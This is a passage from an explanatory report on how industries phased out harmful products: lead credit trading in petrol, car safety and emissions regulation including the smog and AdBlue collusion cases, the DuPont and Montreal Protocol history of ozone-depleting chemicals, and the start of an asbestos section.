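Small refineries often lacked that equipment, so removing lead cost them more. From late 1982, the EPA let refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference as credits to refineries that used more.

Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol a quarter, with 1.5 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit falls to 1.1. Each has to remove 4 million grams. Refinery A can remove lead for half a cent a gram, and refinery B for one and a half cents. Credits sell for one cent a gram.

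| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| A's petrol | 1.1 grams a gallon | 0.7 grams a gallon |
| B's petrol | 1.1 grams a gallon | 1.5 grams a gallon |
| A pays | $20,000 to remove lead | $40,000 to remove lead, and gets $40,000 back from B |
| B pays | $60,000 to remove lead | $40,000 for credits |
| Cost of removing lead | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Lead in all the petrol | 22 million grams | 22 million grams |

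Both refineries are $20,000 better off, and the public breathes the same amount of lead. The location of the dirtier refinery hardly matters, because the lead comes out of car exhausts all over the country.

In 1985, refineries could also save credits to use when limits became stricter. They cut lead early and saved 10.6 billion grams' worth of credits, more than the EPA had forecast. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving credits together cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

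The system also led to fraud and error. Some firms claimed credits for petrol they never made. Hundreds of service stations became "refineries" under the rules by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered the lead per gallon and earned them credits. Their reports were full of mistakes and overwhelmed the EPA's checks. The EPA began auditing suspect refineries and in 1987 proposed more than $54 million in penalties.

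The 1985 limits rested on an unusually favourable cost-benefit analysis. For 1986, the EPA expected refiners to pay an extra $608 million and the public to gain $7.8 billion, in 1983 dollars. About $5.9 billion of that gain came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, for which the evidence was least settled. Without it, the gains to children's health, vehicle maintenance, fuel economy and air quality were still about three times the cost. The agency calculated that a complete ban in 1988 would also be worthwhile, but did not impose one because it feared that some older engines needed a little lead.

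### How much the car makers' needs contributed

Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. The limits still kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air, and by 1981 they had helped bring lead down to a level that new cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987.

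The converter also divided the industries that had defended lead. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and a decade later it needed petrol without Ethyl's lead additive. Car makers adopted converters somewhat reluctantly, and Ford's president told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that he had hoped to confine them to California. They needed converters to meet the emission limits in the Clean Air Act, not because they were concerned about lead, so this part of the phase-out also depended on a binding rule. There were other possible reasons to remove lead, since the Soviet Union had begun to do so in the late 1960s, before car makers fitted converters.

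### What happened to lead in people's blood

A federal health survey happened to be under way as the use of lead in petrol fell. Between February 1976 and February 1980, average blood lead in the United States dropped by 5.4 micrograms per decilitre, or about 37 per cent. The drop remained after statisticians allowed for age, sex, race, income, region, season and whether people lived in cities. Changes in diet or exposure to paint were unlikely to explain it.

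Evidence from other countries strengthens the case, because they removed lead at different times. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies from around the world, including an earlier analysis that found a median correlation of 0.94 between petrol lead and blood lead across 17 studies. Mumbai fits this pattern, even though blood lead hardly changed there while refiners halved the lead in each litre over ten years. Petrol consumption roughly doubled in that period, so the total amount of lead burned stayed about the same.

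Other sources of lead mattered too. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 although the lead content of petrol did not. The United States also restricted lead in paint and plumbing. In Utah, lead in residents' hair fell about a hundredfold from the 1970s to the 2020s, but Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) note in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* that local smelters had closed as well. Petrol accounts for only part of the decline in lead exposure, but its contribution is hard to doubt. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to less than 5 per cent by the early 1990s.

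### The last countries, and small aircraft

The United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002. Most of Africa had stopped using it by 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

Octel, the world's main producer of tetraethyl lead, tried to keep its remaining customers. In 2010, under its new name, Innospec, it pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to secure sales of the additive. American regulators said it had also paid Iraqi officials to make sure a rival additive failed a field test. Using bribery to block a substitute fits the profit explanation better than the competitive trap.

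Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars. Its state oil company, Sonatrach, ran out of stocks in July 2021, nearly a century after Kettering's laboratory found the additive.

Small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded fuel. In October 2023 the EPA found that their lead emissions endanger public health, much as it had found for cars fifty years earlier. But in 2024 Congress barred American airports that had recently sold leaded fuel from restricting it before the end of 2030. An airport can restrict it sooner if it first offers an approved unleaded fuel that works in nearly all piston-engine aircraft.

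## How car makers came to fit safety and pollution equipment

Car makers adopted the catalytic converter because they needed it to meet emission limits. Nearly twenty years earlier, Ford had tried to sell safety equipment that no law required. The saying "safety doesn't sell" came out of that attempt, and the industry repeated it for decades.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

By the mid-1950s researchers had good evidence about how people were hurt in crashes. A team at Cornell University collected police and medical reports from several states. It found that being thrown out of the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many drivers believed they were safer if thrown clear.

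According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, Ford and Chrysler gave Cornell $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half the project's budget, while General Motors (GM) refused to contribute. In 1955 a GM engineer chaired a trade association committee that concluded seat belts were not essential for safe driving and that recommending them would be unethical. Ford and Chrysler rejected its report, and the association never published it.

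Ford's 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash. Seat belts and dashboard padding cost extra. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent and set aside a third of the total to promote safety. Chevrolet, GM's biggest brand, advertised speed and power and took the lead in sales. In late January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered the publicity department to play down safety, and by late summer the company's advertisements no longer mentioned it.

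The sales figures do not support the idea that safety hurt Ford. The market shrank in 1956, but Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 per cent. Chevrolet restyled its cars that year and Ford barely changed its own, which could explain Chevrolet's lead.

Demand for the optional equipment was respectable. About 45 per cent of buyers ordered the padding. Ford said one buyer in seven ordered belts, though another count was 11 per cent. By comparison, only 4 per cent had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that the company needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Still, at least six buyers in seven went without belts, so the campaign is weak evidence that the market alone would have put belts in every car.

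Ford may have given up because of pressure from GM. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom Ronan follows on this point, wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object, and that others appealed to former GM men in Ford's management. GM reportedly feared that talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether. The account of the calls fits GM's earlier opposition to belts, but it is second-hand. If it is true, GM wanted nobody to compete on safety, which is closer to collusion than to a competitive trap. For a few months before that, competition had encouraged safety. GM had said it would not offer belts, but changed its mind after Ford's launch.

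Ronan, assuming that everyone would have worn seat belts, calculates that the ten-year delay in adopting them caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That figure is far too high, because in the early 1980s, when nearly every American car had belts, only about one driver in nine wore one.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 law

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that car makers knew how to make crashes survivable but spent their money on styling. GM's leaders had told a Senate hearing that July that the company spent about $1 million a year on outside safety research, against a profit of $1.7 billion. Nader's first chapter attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair, which he said could go out of control in a turn. A federal study in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but his wider charge against the industry did not depend on that claim.

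GM hired private detectives, who followed Nader and asked his acquaintances about his politics and private life. Reporters found out, and in March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee. The industry then offered to write voluntary standards through its trade association. Congress chose binding ones, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

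The act required the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars sold in the country, including imports, so no maker could gain by leaving the equipment out. Makers also had to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered seat belts, padding, door latches and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Ford had offered much of this equipment twelve years earlier.

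Congress would probably have passed some law without the scandal. Annual road deaths had risen from about 36,000 in 1960 to about 47,000 in 1965. Many states already required belts in new cars, and car makers had begun fitting front lap belts as standard in 1964. Johnson had asked Congress for a road safety law in January 1966, before the public knew about the detectives. The scandal more likely made the law stronger, because it discredited car makers just as they were asking Congress to trust voluntary standards.

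### Fewer deaths, and Peltzman's objection

In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled. By 2025 the rate had fallen 80 per cent to 1.10, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now sets the standards. The National Safety Council, a charity that counts deaths somewhat more broadly, estimates in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* that the rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.12, down 3.4 per cent from a year earlier.

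The law was not the only cause of this decline. The rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1961, before rising slightly. Better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also helped after 1966. In 2015, the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated the effect of safety equipment alone by comparing what happened in crashes to people with and without each kind. He calculated that it saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His total includes equipment that makers fitted before the government required it.

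Comparisons of this kind mostly look at what happens once a crash has occurred, so they would overestimate the benefit of safer cars if those cars led people to drive less carefully and crash more often. The economist Sam Peltzman made this objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so those with less to fear from a crash will take more risks. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without the federal standards, and compared the prediction with the actual figures. Fewer people inside cars had died than predicted, but more pedestrians had, and he found no net saving of life.

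If equipment halves the chance of dying in a crash, drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit to themselves. Later studies mostly found a smaller response. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers took somewhat more risk, but that the equipment's protective effect was much larger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that deaths among car occupants fell when states required people to wear seat belts, and they found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the cars.

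Drivers do seem to take more risks with some safety equipment, as Peltzman argued. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and observers saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes taking more risks. Drivers are probably more likely to respond to better brakes, which they can feel at every stop, than to a collapsible steering column, which few ever think about. The evidence as a whole suggests that riskier driving cancelled part of the gain from safety equipment, but only a small part of the gain from seat belts.

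### Crash-test ratings and the fight over airbags

A buyer in 1956 had no way to compare how well two cars would protect a family in a crash. In 1979 NHTSA began running new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, five miles an hour faster than the legal standard, and publishing the results. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a harder test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Many models did badly at first, and makers redesigned them. The institute later found that drivers of cars with its top rating were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest. It is harder to show how many buyers chose a car for its rating, but makers evidently thought enough did to justify the redesigns.

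The history of the airbag shows more clearly how demand changed. In 1969 the government first proposed requiring protection that worked without any action by the driver. Car makers replied that airbags were expensive and unproven, and that buyers did not want them. GM offered them on some large cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. The Carter administration ordered automatic protection in 1977, the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that regulators had not justified the cancellation.

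The rule that followed in 1984 let makers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened automatically. The belts were cheaper, but many drivers hated them. Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had been a prominent opponent of airbags, made driver airbags standard in all its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them. Other makers were also moving toward airbags before a 1991 law required them in front seats by the 1998 model year. Safety had become a selling point by then, but only after a binding rule had required every maker to pay for some form of automatic protection.

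The makers' technical doubts about airbags had some basis. Early airbags inflated so hard that they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. But NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving about 50,000 lives by 2017.

### The joint research programme on exhaust

Ford tried to get ahead of its rivals on safety equipment, but the Justice Department alleged that the car makers had agreed that none of them would get ahead of the others on exhaust controls.

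Los Angeles had suffered from smog since the early 1940s. By the mid-1950s most scientists accepted that it formed when sunlight acted on car exhaust. In 1953 a county official, Kenneth Hahn, asked Ford what it was doing about the problem, and the company replied that exhaust vapours dispersed quickly and did not pollute the air. That year the car makers agreed to research the problem together. They also licensed patents to one another so that all of them could use any advance one firm made.

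Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts how little pollution equipment car makers fitted. GM added a device to its California cars for 1961 that dealt with crankcase fumes, using a technique known since the 1930s, but it did nothing about the exhaust. In 1964 S. Smith Griswold, the head of pollution control in Los Angeles, said the car makers' joint agreement had guaranteed that "no manufacturer would break ranks".

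California tested that claim the same year. State law required exhaust controls once officials had approved at least two workable devices, and they approved four from companies outside the car industry. The car makers, who had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, then fitted their own controls to their 1966 cars in California. This is the best evidence that they had been holding back, although a one-year difference cannot show how much of the previous decade's delay was avoidable.

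The Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others. According to the department, they had agreed that no company would introduce a device until all were ready, and had set common dates for introducing devices. The companies denied the accusation and said that joint research was meant to speed progress.

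No court decided who was right. A grand jury had spent eighteen months on the evidence without indicting anyone, and the companies settled the civil suit without admitting liability (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1970). Cities and states objected to the settlement because an admission would have helped them claim triple damages. The judge still approved it in October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed the approval in March 1970.

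Such a programme could cause delay, whatever the engineers intended. A firm that must share its invention gains little by being first. Regulators also judge what is feasible partly by what is already on sale, so one firm's success would have raised the standard for every firm. While they all waited, each could truthfully say that the industry was still studying the problem. Sharing a patent had helped the match makers stop using white phosphorus when a prohibitive tax was approaching, but the car makers had no deadline until California set one.

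The settlement barred the companies from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators on safety and emission standards. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed not to renew it. The federal court in Los Angeles set that agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because the Justice Department had skipped the public explanation and comment that the law required.

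### The German agreement on diesel tanks

Forty years after the first smog suit was filed, three German car groups made an agreement concerning nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines produce and which damage the lungs. The agreement later led to the first European cartel fines based solely on limiting technical development. A car can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue removes more of them, but requires either a bigger tank, which takes up boot space, or more frequent refills.

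Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings on these systems. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small AdBlue tanks, which for most makers meant 8 to 10 litres, enough for 10,000 kilometres. The European Commission's summary of the case, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), states that the companies knew more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal requirement in some real driving conditions. They signalled to one another that they would not aim to exceed the requirement. The coordination lasted until October 2014, when they accepted that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

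Their tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* presents this as proof that the company acted independently. This was no defence, because European law forbids an agreement meant to restrict competition even if nobody carries it out, as Hornkohl and Jorna (2021) explain in *Uncharted legal territory*. They also note that the Commission dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, because it lacked evidence. They add that it did not decide whether any of the cars met the emission limits.

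Daimler reported the cartel in December 2015, three months after the separate scandal over Volkswagen's test-cheating software broke. It escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen, which came forward seven months later, paid €502 million, and BMW paid €373 million.

The Commission argued that the three groups would otherwise have competed to offer cleaner cars and longer intervals between refills. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubt that cleaner cars attracted buyers. They estimate that the average tank held 16 litres, 13 litres too few for the car to meet the legal limit on the road. Each extra litre would have cost the maker about €42, and buyers would have paid €231 to keep the boot space that the larger tank took up. A maker that complied alone would therefore have been worse off by nearly €780 a car, before counting any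 penalty it avoided by meeting the limit.

On that view, each firm already had a competitive reason to clean too little, and the agreement made doing so safer. A tiny tank would have looked suspicious if only one of the three makers had used it. A firm that was breaking the limit itself was also unlikely to report the others, and all three would share the blame if they were caught. The economists estimate that acting together cut the firms' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million and cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. The ranges are wide because nobody can observe what the firms would have done separately. In one scenario the whole industry would have complied, and in another it would have broken the limits anyway. The Commission's fines totalled €875 million, less than the lowest estimate of the damage.

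The European Commission did not object to the car makers' technical meetings as such. In a letter to the companies (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), its competition department listed joint work that it saw no reason to take action against, including a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, a standard filler neck and minimum quality requirements for parts. The main reason was that none of these appeared to limit how well a car cleaned its exhaust, and each maker stayed free to do better. The distinction between joint work that limits performance and joint work that does not also matters in the antitrust dispute over safety talks between AI developers. The department also accepted that the makers could prepare a common position on future emission laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. The American settlement of 1969 had been stricter about such common positions.

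## How ozone-destroying chemicals were phased out

American car makers opposed binding safety standards until Congress imposed them. The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also spent years opposing rules. But in 1986 the largest of them, DuPont, came out in favour of limiting the chemicals worldwide. By 1996, rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley, who had worked on leaded petrol there, developed them in 1928 as refrigerator coolants. They do not burn and are not poisonous, unlike ammonia, which many refrigerators then used. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how manufacturers later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and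 nearly a quarter of the world's.

### The 1974 hypothesis

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. In a paper in *Nature* in 1974, they proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 kilometres up, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

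Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the second step releases the chlorine atom, a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so the two chemists were predicting a serious harm that nobody had yet observed.

DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

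### Why the aerosol ban did not end growth

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer that made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large firms followed. Spray makers could switch easily because butane and propane were cheap propellants. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required labels on them, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most of them nationwide.

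The American ban covered only aerosol sprays. European governments rejected this approach, and their producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The loss of the aerosol market left American producers with too much capacity. Competition for the remaining customers kept the price of CFCs, after inflation, roughly constant for more than a decade, so makers of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had little reason to use less of them. By the mid-1980s, growth in those uses had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use.

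In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The pressure soon eased. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from the 16 per cent of a few years earlier to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

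DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Several firms sold the same CFCs, so a producer that stopped alone would have lost its customers to the others.

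DuPont had already complained that American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban. But most of those sales disappeared because Americans switched to sprays without CFCs. Foreign rivals had not taken them, since CFCs were too cheap to be worth shipping far. A producer that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost sales mostly to other American companies, and a national rule could have prevented this by binding them all. DuPont opposed such a rule, which suggests that before 1986 it kept making CFCs more to protect its own sales than because competition gave it no choice.

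### DuPont's change of position, 1985 to 1988

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station fell by about a third every spring. Nobody had predicted such a large or sudden loss. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural conditions caused it, but the "hole" alarmed the public in a way that forecasts of gradual thinning had not.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the risk using the industry's production figures. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the head of the Alliance also believed that the United States would now impose strict rules unless industry acted. That September the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont then publicly did the same.

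Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. DuPont supported it, although the company still said the science justified only a limit on production, not an immediate cut. DuPont preferred the treaty to the faster American phase-out that the EPA might otherwise have imposed, and its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

Aircraft measurements over Antarctica that autumn linked the ozone hole to chlorine. On 15 March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, by as much as 6 per cent in winter. Nine days later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

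### New science or commercial advantage

DuPont later gave the scientific explanation, writing that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" in 1988 because of the panel's report. The dates support this for the final step. On 4 March 1988, Heckert wrote to three senators that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", a statement that the environmental group Greenpeace reprinted in *Du Pont*. The evidence changed over the next twenty days, but the company's costs and products can hardly have changed in that time.

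Science contributed to the 1986 shift but explains it less well, because the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. DuPont had argued against further rules partly on the grounds that world CFC production was not growing, and by 1986 its own figures showed that growth had returned.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* gives the commercial explanation. DuPont's managers realised that limits on CFCs would raise their price and move customers to newer products. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

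The profit figures make this plausible. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's profits, and the company had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. At five times the price, a producer could lose half its volume and still have two and a half times the revenue. The substitutes also cost more to make, but they required advanced engineering and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that this advantage was behind DuPont's decision in 1986. Some observers have pointed to expiring patents instead, but DuPont officials said these had no influence.

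The commercial explanation also fits the dates poorly. In 1980, CFC profits were already poor and DuPont had found promising substitutes, yet it dropped the research and fought the EPA. By 1986 the ozone hole had made regulation likely, and only regulation could make customers pay for the substitutes. Commercial advantage probably explains why DuPont supported an international rule instead of continuing to fight, while the new evidence explains why it changed its position in 1986 and again in 1988.

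DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, initially at $1.37 a pound, which took away part of the profit that scarcity created. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder ozone-destroying chemicals that DuPont wanted to sell as a stopgap.

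### Scheduled cuts and a fund for poorer countries

The treaty set limits for each country and left governments to decide how to meet them. Its first timetable was modest, but the members tightened it twice within five years.

| Agreement | What richer countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | hold use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998 |
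| London, 1990 | stop by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | stop by 1996, apart from a few essential uses |

The treaty made its limits fairly easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the members regularly. The members can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that opposed it. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because each country has to ratify the change.

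Poorer countries got ten more years to comply. They argued in 1990 that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs. But their own use was growing quickly and could have undone the cuts elsewhere. At the London meeting, the richer countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed on the fund.

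The fund is still running. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is unspent from earlier years.

### How the trade ban made joining pay

A country outside the treaty could have kept using cheap CFCs and attracted the factories that members were closing. The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them in 1990 and stop selling CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products that contained CFCs, unless the exporting country could show that it was obeying the limits. The Berne Convention on matches had also closed its members' markets, but it did not cut off supplies to outsiders.

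Suppose a country exports refrigerators to ten foreign markets and earns 1 unit of income from each. Using CFCs instead of substitutes saves it 4 units. Without a trade ban, it is always 4 units better off outside the treaty. With a ban, staying outside means losing the income from every market that has joined.

| Foreign markets in the treaty | Country stays out | Country joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
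| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

Once more than four of its markets have joined, the country does better by joining too, which adds to the pressure on the next country. But the ban has no effect until some countries have joined, so the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world CFC use, had ratified it. When it took effect in January 1989, countries making up most of the market had already joined.

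Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, as we would expect if its ban on trade with non-members worked. But the ban's effect is hard to measure because there are no non-members left for comparison. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in early 1992 as members prepared to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. For China and India, the fund that helped developing countries pay for the phase-out was probably at least as important as the ban.

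### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all CFC production worldwide. After that, CFC-11, which foam makers had used to create the bubbles in insulation, should have leaked only from old buildings and appliances, in gradually falling amounts.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. They inferred that the source was in the Northern Hemisphere because the gap between concentrations in the two hemispheres had widened, and they used air samples from Hawaii to narrow it to eastern Asia.

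Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11, preferring it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published stronger evidence from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They used weather records to work out where the air at each station had come from, and found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

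China's government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. Enforcement is the most likely cause, because the fall was fast and emissions from eastern China fell by a matching amount. Cheating still saved money under the treaty. Outsiders could detect the breach by measuring the air, but it took them about six years, and only a government with power over the factories could stop it.

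### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. The latest complete scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates assume that current policies stay in place, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency that co-sponsors the assessments. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

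The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. A NASA researcher estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

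An exemption in the treaty could slow the recovery. Companies may still make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials (feedstocks) for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape. Emissions have been higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstocks and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

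New breaches may also become harder to find. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed adding stations to measure the banned chemicals in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on the arrangements.

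### The warming effect of the substitutes

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, replaced CFCs in many products. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The one that car makers chose for air conditioning warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate at first. The danger was that the world's use of HFCs was growing quickly, by 10 to 15 per cent a year by 2016.

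In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the same system. Richer countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, and most poorer countries by 80 per cent by 2045. Without the agreement, HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, according to projections in the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The cuts should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

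DuPont supported limits on HFCs too, and was again developing replacements. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. But scientists still measure more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for. HFC-23 is an especially powerful greenhouse gas that escapes during the manufacture of another coolant.

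## How lawsuits drove out asbestos in the United States

The Montreal Protocol removed CFCs through a rule that eventually bound every country, but American firms stopped nearly all their use of asbestos without a general ban. They used 803,000 tonnes in 1973 but have used no more than 500 tonnes in any year since 2018, according to Daniel Flanagan of the US Geological Survey in *Asbestos* (2026). In between, hundreds of thousands of people sued the companies that had made or used asbestos. Most had breathed the dust decades before they sued.

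Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and is cheap to mine. Manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, roofing, cement, brakes, hair dryers and children's toys. People who breathe the fibres can develop lung cancer, asbestosis, which is a sometimes fatal scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. These diseases typically appear 20 to 40 years after first exposure.

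### What the manufacturers knew

In 1924 an English doctor described asbestosis in a worker who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos cloth. The British government then investigated textile factories, and in 1930 its inspectors reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined. Britain began regulating the industry the next year.

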